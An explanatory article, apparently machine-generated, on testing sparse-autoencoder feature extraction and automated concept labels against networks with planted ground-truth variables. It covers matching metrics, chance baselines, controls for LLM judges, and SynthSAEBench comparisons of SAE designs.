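# Testing automated concept labels on networks whose internal variables are known

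## What a concept label claims, and why the true answer has to be planted

Automated concept labelling describes the inside of a neural network in words. One program splits the network's internal numbers into many components, and a language model gives each component a short description, such as "mathematics" or "misspelled words". Researchers use these descriptions to monitor a model, explain its outputs and choose components to alter. The descriptions are hard to check because nobody knows what the components of an ordinary network should be. Some researchers therefore build networks whose internal variables they choose in advance, run the labelling tools on them, and compare the labels with those variables.

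### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each number in the vector is the output of one unit, or neuron. Trying to understand a language model by working out what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

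The usual alternative is to look for directions. On this view, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and each feature has its own direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. The activation is then a weighted sum, a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out this picture in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They also considered three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any of them, which matters when asking whether a tool has found the "true" features.

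A two-dimensional space can hold only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold more if they may overlap. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored extra features, with some interference between them.

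A small example shows why rarity matters. Suppose three features, "recipe", "French" and "computer code", share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An English recipe activates only "recipe", at strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. A French recipe activates both "recipe" and "French" at strength 2, so the activation is about (1, 1.73). The same procedure gives 1, 1 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so the procedure detects none of them.

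### Sparse autoencoders

The example gave the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that has to learn them from activations alone. Its encoder computes f = ReLU(E(a − b) + e), where E is a matrix of learned weights, b and e are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as â = Df + b. Each entry of f is a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction that latent adds to â.

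Training adjusts all of these numbers to make ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) small. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Designers usually fix each decoder direction at length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the latents smaller and the directions longer. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents. The L0 of the SAE is the average number of latents active on one input, and the L0 of the features is defined the same way. An SAE with three latents and the three directions above would rebuild every one-feature input perfectly, at an L0 of 1.

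Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 latents as the typical range, with fewer than 1% active on any one input.

A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because the training loss doesn't refer to concepts or to how the rest of the network uses the activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish good reconstruction from recovery of the intended features, because quite different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations, especially when the underlying factors tend to occur together.

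### From latents to labels

Mapping activations to concepts takes two steps. The extraction step finds candidate features, and the naming step gives each one a label, which is a word or short description of a human concept. The mapping is unsupervised, meaning that nobody specifies in advance which concepts to look for. Kim and colleagues give two simple examples. A latent that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label "mathematics", and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets a label about typos.

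People could do this by hand for a hundred latents but not for a hundred thousand. The automated version comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had GPT-4 write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper open-source version for SAE latents, and many later studies follow it. It runs as follows:

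1. Run the network over a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each in which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ask it for a description of the pattern.
3. Give a language model, the scorer, the label and a fresh set of excerpts, and ask it to predict where the latent is active.

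The choice of excerpts in the second step strongly affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the most strongly activating excerpts were crisp but fitted only those excerpts, while labels written from excerpts across the full range of activation strengths were sometimes too broad to mean much.

The third step produces an auto-interpretability score, of which there are several kinds. A simulation score is the correlation between how strongly the latent fires at each token and how strongly the scorer predicts it will fire. A detection score measures how well the scorer predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt. A fuzzing score measures how well the scorer identifies excerpts in which the marked tokens are the ones where the latent fires. Simulation takes the most compute. Fuzzing and detection are more useful together, because a label that names the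 right words but misses the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

Researchers still use this design in late 2026, with refinements. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different companies write one-sentence labels and test each other's, on separate sets of articles. The test includes harder negatives, which are excerpts where the latent doesn't fire but another latent with a similar direction does. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scorer gets a label of at most 20 words and has to sort documents by how strongly the latent fires on them.

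One can also name features without excerpts. If the similarities among some features follow the same pattern as the similarities among some concepts, one can pair the features with the concepts by matching the two patterns.

### Three claims in one label

Suppose a latent in a language model has the label "sentiment". A reader may take this to mean any of three things:

- **Prediction.** On ordinary text, the latent fires where the text expresses sentiment.
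- **Representation.** Sentiment is the variable that the network represents along this direction.
- **Use.** The network draws on this direction when its output depends on sentiment, for instance when it chooses between "loved" and "hated" as the next word.

An auto-interpretability score directly measures only how well a label predicts a latent's activations. Suppose a latent responds to strong adjectives, such as "dreadful" and "superb". In a sample full of film reviews, strong adjectives and sentiment go together, so a scorer given the label "sentiment" will predict the latent well. The label still names the wrong variable, because the latent fires on a neutral weather report that mentions a dreadful storm and does not fire on "I want my two hours back". Unless the test contains enough sentences like these, they will barely lower the score.

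Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculated how easily scoring can miss such an error. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", that chance is about 1 in 2,000, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though one of the two years it names is wrong.

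Huang and colleagues then took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and built a harsher test, using sentences written to fit each label and sentences on which the neuron had actually fired. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired. Within this group, the original score did not predict accuracy on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). The test used neurons and early labels, so its figures do not carry over to today's SAEs, but the sampling problem does. Harder negatives reduce that problem only for the confusions that somebody thought to include. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) also found, using networks with random weights, that a good score need not depend on what a network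 learned.

A label can also be right about a latent and still leave most of the activation unexplained. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines a task in which a language model must work out which of two named people receives something. Fifteen latents selective for names explained 30.7% of the variance in the activation, while the whole SAE explained 99.7%. Even if it is true that a latent stands for Mary, that latent may not hold everything the network represents about Mary at that point.

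It is even harder to establish how the network uses a neuron or latent. Bills and colleagues pointed out that their labels describe only what a neuron responds to. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the network count sentences, and the firing pattern would be the same in both cases. The sentiment latent could likewise track sentiment accurately while nothing later in the network uses it. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) treats latents that are active on angry or joyful text only as candidates, and estimates how much each contributes to the model's answer by deleting them.

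Bricken and colleagues did both kinds of test on a latent that fires on Arabic script. A simple program can check for Arabic script because its characters occupy known Unicode ranges. The script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Deleting the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is about as good as evidence for a label gets in a natural network, and it depended on a concept that is unusually easy to check. As they noted, no such program exists for "text about fantasy games", or for sentiment.

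Interventions can mislead too. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a worked example with an activation of three numbers, adapted here to sentiment. Suppose a positive review produces (2, 0, 1), a negative one produces (0, 0, 0), and the network's verdict is the sum of the second and third numbers, which is 1 for the positive review and 0 for the negative. The first number tracks sentiment but does not affect the verdict. The second affects the verdict but is always zero in practice. If a latent has the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, copying its value from the positive review into the negative one changes the negative review's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its verdict to 1. The latent predicts sentiment, and editing it changes the verdict, yet the network normally distinguishes the reviews using only the third number, which the edit did not change. Conversely, removing a latent that the network does use may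 have no effect, because the network may carry the same information along a second path.

Something like this gap shows up in practice. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines published latents that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it does not. Turning these latents up or down changed whether the model declined to answer, but swapping in the values they take on real inputs transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference in behaviour between known and unknown names. The latents can be used to steer the model effectively, but they seem to contribute little to its ordinary decision about whether to answer.

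### Why natural networks have no answer key

Checking whether "sentiment" names the right variable requires knowing which variables the network represents. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good but leaves no record of what any direction stands for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call this lack of known true features a key obstacle to improving SAEs. Human judges do not remove this obstacle, because a person who reads the excerpts has the same evidence as the explainer and can make the same mistake.

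Researchers use substitutes for the true answer. Kim and colleagues have three language models label each latent and treat agreement among them as a sign of reliability, though they acknowledge that the models may share biases. They also note that a low score doesn't show whether the latent mixes unrelated things or is clean but poorly labeled. Others use indirect measures of SAE quality, but Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that a measure can give the same result every time and still track the wrong thing.

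The remedy is to plant the variables. A planted feature is a variable, direction or concept that the experimenter built into the network or its data. The answer key lists each planted feature and when it is active. With this key and a rule for matching latents to planted features, experimenters can check the extraction step and the naming step separately.

There are three main ways to plant a true answer. The first uses synthetic activations instead of a network. The experimenter picks a set of directions, switches them on and off at chosen rates, and adds them up into vectors for the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to decompose. The second is to train an ordinary network on data whose hidden variables are known, such as transcripts of a board game, where the position after every move is known. The third is compilation, in which software translates a short program into a network's weights, so that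 the location of each program variable in the network is known.

These answer keys can test different claims. Synthetic activations have exactly known directions, but those directions don't represent anything a language model could describe, so Chanin had to leave automated labelling out of the synthetic part of his audit. The activations also don't feed into any later computation, so they can't be used to test claims about use. A network trained on game transcripts has real concepts to name, but the experimenter still has to establish that it represents the board at all. A compiled network has known answers for both representation and use, but its weights don't come from training.

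## Scoring a mapping against a known answer

With an answer key in hand, experimenters score a mapping in four steps:

1. Match latents to planted features.
2. Measure how good the matches are.
3. Compare each latent's label with the true name of the feature it matches.
4. Find out what a mapping that has learned nothing would score.

The experimenter first matches latents to planted features, because nothing in training makes latent 1 stand for planted feature 1, and the number of latents often differs from the number of planted features. The matching rule determines which true name the experimenter compares each label with, and two reasonable rules can give the same SAE quite different scores.

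### Matching by direction

If the experimenter planted directions, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a latent with decoder direction w and a planted feature with direction d, cos(w, d) = w·d / (‖w‖‖d‖). It equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Its square is the share of w's squared length that lies along d, so a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% perpendicular to d.

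The simplest rule pairs every planted feature with its nearest latent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define the recovery of feature i as

Recovery(i) = maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)

and count the features for which it exceeds 0.8. One can report either the average of these values or the share above a threshold, which *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) calls the feature recovery rate. There is no agreed threshold. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) uses 0.90 and 0.95, and the choice matters a lot: in one of its settings the median best cosine was 0.727, but on average only 23 of 256 planted features reached 0.90.

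Under this rule one latent can be the nearest for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rules that out by pairing latents and features one to one. It comes from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals. Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed it in 2016 for checking estimated signals against the true sources, according to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to the directions of an SAE. With L latents and N planted features,

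MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × the largest possible sum of |cos(wⱼ, dᵢ)| over one-to-one pairings.

Because of the absolute value, a latent pointing in exactly the opposite direction to a feature counts as a perfect match. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, quickly finds the best pairing of latents with features. Trying every pairing is impractical, since even 20 latents and 20 features can be paired in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

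Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a measure that starts from the latents. For each latent j they find the nearest planted feature, i*(j). Uniqueness is the number of different features that turn up, divided by the number of latents:

Uniqueness = |{i*(1), …, i*(L)}| / L.

Suppose an experimenter plants three perpendicular features, A, B and C, and an SAE learns three latents with these cosines:

| | A | B | C |
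|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Latent 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Latent 3 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The nearest latent to A is latent 1, at 0.95. The nearest to both B and C is latent 3, at 0.71 and 0.69. Mean recovery is 0.78, and one of the three features passes the 0.8 threshold. The best one-to-one pairing is latent 1 with A, latent 2 with B and latent 3 with C, which gives an MCC of (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.69)/3 = 0.65. The features nearest to latents 1, 2 and 3 are A, A and B, so uniqueness is 2 of 3.

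The SAE has learned one good latent, one near-duplicate of it, and one blend of B and C. You can't see this from any of the four numbers alone. Mean recovery counts the blend twice, leaves out the duplicate, and can never fall when more latents are added. The MCC includes a meaningless pairing of latent 2 with B, and three mediocre latents at 0.65 each would have given the same MCC. Uniqueness requires no minimum similarity, so latent 3 counts as tracking B because 0.71 is slightly more than 0.69. The threshold count treats B as entirely missing. At a threshold of 0.65, all three features would pass, with the blend credited for two of them.

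The MCC also ignores anything left unmatched, because it divides by the smaller of L and N. Deleting latents 2 and 3 from the example raises the MCC from 0.65 to 0.95, while mean recovery falls to 0.37. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same effect with ten independent variables, where a representation that keeps one perfectly and drops the other nine still gets an MCC of 1.0. This matters in practice because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs of 4,096 latents on 16,384 planted features, which leaves at least 12,288 features unmatched and out of the score. In that setting, the MCC measures the quality of the matched latents but gives very little information about how many of the planted features the SAE has found.

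The two rules also give latent 3 different names. The MCC pairs it with C, but the nearest-feature rule pairs it with B. The label "B" would therefore be wrong under the MCC, although the best label would mention both B and C.

### Matching by activity

An experimenter who trains an ordinary network on data with known variables has no planted directions to compare the latents with, so they have to compare when each latent fires with when each variable is true. Experimenters also check firing when they do have planted directions, because an SAE's encoder and decoder are separate, and a latent can have the correct decoder direction but fire at the wrong times.

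A latent can be scored as a detector for a planted feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's active inputs on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. If a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a latent fires on 150 inputs, including 90 of those 100, the latent's precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.72. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a latent that never fires would be correct on 99% of inputs.

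Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each latent against its nearest planted feature and average over the latents. In the example, latents 1 and 2 would both be detectors of A, and nobody would ask whether anything detects C. Coverage averages over the known variables instead:

Coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ F1(latent j, variable i).

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) apply this score to language models trained on chess games, where the variables are properties of the board. They credit the score to Karvonen and colleagues (2024). A property that no latent tracks lowers coverage, but one latent can be the best detector for several properties, as latent 3 was for B and C.

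F1 also ignores how strongly a latent fires. A second version of the MCC keeps this information by correlating activations with the known variables instead of comparing directions. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) picks the latent that correlates best with each concept on one dataset, then reports the correlation on another dataset in which the concepts vary independently. It does not require one-to-one pairs. Using a second dataset matters because the best of several thousand latents will correlate well partly by luck. The concepts in it need to be independent because, if French text is usually about cooking, a latent for "French" will also correlate with "recipe".

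Joshi and colleagues show that correlated variables can badly distort this version of the MCC. They built representations in which every latent mixes all the variables, which should score poorly, but the MCC rose as high as 0.97 as the variables became more correlated. They also found that the score can be too low. If two latents store an angle as its sine and cosine, the angle is fully recoverable from the pair, but neither latent correlates perfectly with it. The MCC was about 0.85 with two latents per variable and about 0.65 with ten. They constructed these representations by hand, so the results show that the score can fail in these ways but not how often it does for trained SAEs. Of the 62 papers they found on recovering hidden variables, 25 relied on this score.

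A match score also leaves out whatever else a latent carries. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, measure this directly. For every pair of concepts i and j, they train a small classifier to predict the true value of j from the learned version of i, and record its AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction). They then build the same table using the true values of i. With k concepts, the impurity score is

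2‖π(learned, true) − π(true, true)‖ / k,

where π is the table of AUCs and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Subtracting the second table is what makes this fair. "Dog" really does predict "animal", so a learned "dog" that predicts "animal" equally well isn't impure. If B and C are independent, however, the true value of B says nothing about C, and a latent like latent 3 would show up at once.

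### What a mapping scores by luck

Whether a cosine indicates recovery depends on the number of dimensions and the number of latents. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. The cosine between two random directions in 100 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The largest of 3,200 such cosines is usually about three and a half standard deviations above zero, so the best match for any given feature among 3,200 random latents has a cosine of about 0.35. A mean recovery of 0.35 in this setting would therefore be no better than chance. A cosine of 0.8 is eight standard deviations above zero and would almost never occur by chance.

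The floor, which is the MCC that random latents reach, falls as the number of dimensions increases. It is about 0.13 for 4,096 random latents in 768 dimensions, but very high in very small experiments. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on 16 features in 8 dimensions, where a rough calculation puts the MCC of 16 random latents at about 0.6. The 0.63 they report for a standard SAE is therefore barely evidence of learning, but the 0.97 they report for their better design is clear evidence.

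For scores based on activity, the chance level depends on the number of samples instead of the number of dimensions. The correlation between a known variable and noise has a standard deviation of about 1/√n over n samples, and Joshi and colleagues derive a chance level for the MCC that grows as √(2 log m / n) with m latents. For 4,096 latents, that is about 0.2 with 400 samples and 0.04 with 10,000. With as many latents as variables and only two samples per latent, they measured a much higher MCC of 0.83 for noise. They recommend running every metric on a random representation of the same size and reporting its score next to the real one, which takes little compute and avoids relying on a formula.

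F1 also has a baseline above zero, because a latent that always fires has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of inputs on which the variable is true. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.02 for a variable that is true 1% of the time and 0.67 for one that is true half the time. Coverage of common board properties can therefore be fairly high even when no latent is useful. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) correct for this by shuffling the answers, recomputing F1 for each concept, and subtracting the shuffled score from the original.

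It helps to know the ceiling as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the answer key to train a separate classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent planted features. The classifiers reached a mean F1 of 0.974, so nearly all the information was there in the activations, and an SAE that does much worse can't blame the data. (The same classifiers had an accuracy of 0.9998, which again shows how little accuracy tells you about rare features.)

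### Comparing a label with the true name

Shuffling the labels among the latents would not change any of the scores so far. Scoring the naming step requires deciding whether a free-text label, such as "words about cooking", matches a true name, such as "recipe".

Both the label and the known answer can be reduced to fixed tags. If the labeller has to choose from a list of K tags, each answer is either right or wrong, and uniform guessing scores 1/K. But the list reveals which concepts to look for, so the mapping is no longer unsupervised. Alternatively, the labeller can write freely, and the text can be translated into tags afterwards.

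Jedryszek and Crook tested automated labels on Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structures. Boltz-1 is a natural network, but biologists have annotated many of the proteins it processes, and these annotations can serve as a partial answer key. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each latent. Before computing any results, the researchers translated each description by hand into a type of amino acid and a biological context. For example, "Fires on zinc-coordination residues" implies that the latent should fire unusually often at annotated zinc-binding sites.

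Splitting the descriptions of 17 latents into claims about the amino acid and claims about its context showed that every amino acid claim held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable context claims did. One description read "leucine or isoleucine at the C-terminal boundary of a helix". The latent fired only on those two amino acids, but it showed no preference for that location. A single right-or-wrong verdict would not have shown which part of the description failed. The results also depended on the baseline. A latent for glycine in loops fired in the predicted context 1.85 times as often as expected from amino acids in general, but only 1.13 times as often as expected from glycines, which tend to sit in loops anyway.

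Hand translation is slow, and tags lose detail. A quicker option is to ask a language model whether the true name and the proposed label mean the same thing. Longer texts, such as the descriptions that AI agents write of parts of compiled networks, more or less require this kind of judge. The experiment also needs a rule for near misses. If the true name is "recipe", the label "food" is too broad, "cake recipes" is too narrow, and "restaurant reviews" is a neighbouring concept. An experiment that accepts all three will give a labeller a much higher score than one that accepts none.

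People can check the judge by grading a sample of the same pairs. Raw agreement is misleading when most labels are right. If a person and a judge each approve 90% of labels at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is defined as (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). In this example, observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17.

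A judge can also fail completely, and the result looks exactly like a failure of the latents. On a different task, Jedryszek and Crook showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five stretches of protein, four in which a latent fired and one intruder, and asked it to pick the intruder. Guessing would score 0.20. In an early pilot every latent scored close to that, which made them suspicious. They then tested the judge on 20 latents that they knew each fired on a particular amino acid, and it scored only 0.17.

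The test was at fault, because the judge was allowed only 16 output tokens and the program that read its replies expected a bare number. When the researchers raised the limit to 512 tokens, so that the model could reason before answering, the score on the same 20 latents rose to 0.97. Changing the wording of the prompt mattered much less, with scores between 0.85 and 0.97. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, had scored 0.86 even with 16 tokens, because it tended to reply with just the number. Without latents of known meaning (a positive control), the researchers could easily have concluded that the SAE was uninterpretable. They also ran a negative control, in which all five stretches came from different latents, so there was no right answer. The judge scored 0.17 on this control, as expected.

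Passing a positive control only shows that the judge can make the kind of distinction the control contains. All 20 control latents were about amino-acid identity. On the 141 latents the study then tested, a rule that used only which amino acids were highlighted scored 0.363, slightly better than the judge's 0.343. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other four, the judge did no better than guessing. The control set for a judge of labels should therefore include not only obvious matches and mismatches but also labels that are too broad, too narrow or that describe a closely related concept, because those are the cases the judge will have to decide.

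### When the network has merged two concepts

Matching works by renaming, which can't fix some errors. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) review this problem in systems where a neural network turns an input into concepts and fixed rules compute the answer from those concepts. Training checks only the final answer, so the network can learn the wrong concepts as long as they lead to the right answers. They call this a reasoning shortcut.

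Their main example is adding handwritten digits. Suppose the training data contains only two sums: images of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. At least three ways of assigning values to the images give perfect answers:

| Image | Intended value | Shuffled | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

After-the-fact matching fully corrects the names in the shuffled network. The experimenter sees that its "4" goes with images of 2, its "1" with images of 3 and so on, and renames them. In the merged network, the value 4 covers images of both 2 and 5. If the experimenter renames it "2", every image of 5 gets the wrong name, and if they rename it "5", every image of 2 does. When the two digits are equally common, even the best renaming is wrong on half of these images.

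Marconato and colleagues describe a measure of merging called concept collapse, 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible concept values and p is the number the network uses. If we count only the four digits in the example, the merged network uses three values, so its collapse is 0.25. The shuffled network has a collapse of 0, so the measure detects only merging. Adding two more sums to the data, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, can prevent the merger, because only the intended values then give correct answers to every sum.

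A blended latent can therefore have two causes. When the experimenter has planted B and C as separate directions, as in the example with three latents, the SAE blended them, and a better SAE might separate them. A trained network, however, may never have kept the two concepts apart. "2 or 5" is then the correct label, even though it would be wrong according to an answer key that lists the digits separately. Training a classifier on activations labeled with the true digits can help distinguish these cases. If the classifier can't tell a 2 from a 5, no extraction step will. If it can, the layer contains the information, but the network may still not treat the two as separate concepts.

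The answer key may also list more variables than the network needs to represent. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance follows from temperature, and voltage follows from current and resistance, so a network that represents only temperature and current has lost no information. Scored against all four variables, it would seem to have missed half of them. None of the metrics they tested detected this kind of redundancy when one variable depended on two others together. Experimenters who choose the variables themselves can avoid the problem by first checking whether any variable follows from the rest.

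## Planting feature directions in synthetic activations

The simplest way to plant features is to generate the activations artificially. Elhage and colleagues used sparse artificial features in 2022 to study how a small network stores them. To test an SAE, the experimenter instead chooses how the features are stored and checks whether the SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues, who take their measure of recovery from a 2022 report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, point out that earlier tests of this kind typically gave the SAE only about twice as many latents as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models have 32 to 256 times as many.

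### Generating the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, the largest standard test of this kind, by extending a recipe that researchers in signal processing had long used. It has four steps:

1. **Draw the directions.** Each planted feature i gets a random vector dᵢ of length one. A short optimisation then pushes the vectors slightly apart.
2. **Decide which features fire.** In the simplest version, feature i fires with probability pᵢ, independently of the rest. To make features occur together, the program draws a correlated set of normally distributed numbers, one per feature, and switches a feature on when its number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should fire 5% of the time has a threshold of 1.64.
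3. **Draw the strengths.** Each active feature gets a strength mᵢ from a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, with negative values set to zero.
4. **Add everything up.** With zᵢ = 1 for an active feature and 0 otherwise, and a fixed offset b, the activation is

a = z₁m₁d₁ + z₂m₂d₂ + … + b.

SynthSAEBench also arranges many of its features in trees, to imitate concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A child feature can fire only when its parent does, at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. These rules would make child features rarer than intended, so the program raises their initial firing probabilities.

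One sample might contain "animal" at strength 5.1, "dog" at 4.6 and an unrelated feature at 4.4. The SAE receives only the resulting vector of 768 numbers and has to learn from millions of such vectors which directions produced them.

### What makes a test hard

The generating equation leaves a lot open. SynthSAEBench and the two synthetic datasets of Korznikov and colleagues make quite different choices:

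| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov, equal frequencies | Korznikov, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 | 100 |
| Average cosine with the closest other feature | 0.15 | about 0.35 | about 0.35 |
| Firing probability | 0.0005 to 0.4 | 0.00625 | 0.000003 to 0.063 |
| Average number active | 34 | 20 | 20 |
| Dependence between features | correlation and trees | none | none |
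| Latents in the SAE | 4,096 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

Overlap between directions depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. For N random directions in D dimensions, the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour is roughly proportional to √(ln N / D). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a language model with 2,000 dimensions would overlap by about 0.15, the same as in their benchmark. Even ten trillion features would overlap by less than 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions.

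By this measure, 3,200 features in 100 dimensions are far more crowded than a real language model's features are likely to be. A realistic number of dimensions would make the task easier. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because theirs leaves out correlations between features. They are right that correlations would make it harder, but their argument does not account for the number of dimensions.

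When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, most SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly better but detected the planted features slightly worse. Making firing strengths more variable raised the MCC, which compares directions, because very strong firings make a direction stand out. It also lowered F1, which compares firing, because very weak firings are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

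For realism, SynthSAEBench has four planted features per latent, since a language model presumably has more features than its SAE has latents. Korznikov and colleagues instead gave their SAEs as many latents as features and set the L0 to the true value of 20, so that neither setting could explain a failure.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

The two teams compared several SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero:

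- **Standard** SAEs use the sparsity penalty described earlier.
- **TopK** SAEs keep the k largest latents on each input. **BatchTopK** SAEs keep the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set it to zero below that threshold.
- **Matryoshka** SAEs train nested groups of latents (here the first 128, 512, 2,048 and all 4,096) to reconstruct the activation on their own. This pushes common, general features into the early latents.
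- **Matching pursuit** SAEs choose latents one at a time. They pick the direction that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what is left.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five of these designs on 200 million samples each and repeated every run with five random seeds. The results below are for an L0 of 25, which is about how many of the 4,096 most frequent features are active at once. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

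| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

No SAE design came close to the F1 of 0.974 that classifiers reached when trained on the ground-truth labels. How well an SAE reconstructed the activations was a poor guide to how well it detected the planted features. Matryoshka SAEs detected the features best, even though only the standard design was worse at reconstruction. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but the lowest F1.

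To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which makes the same features overlap more. Greater overlap reduced the explained variance of every design except matching pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. When feature directions overlap heavily, the part of an activation not yet reconstructed will resemble some latent by chance. Matching pursuit can keep selecting such latents to reconstruct the remainder, whether or not the corresponding features are active.

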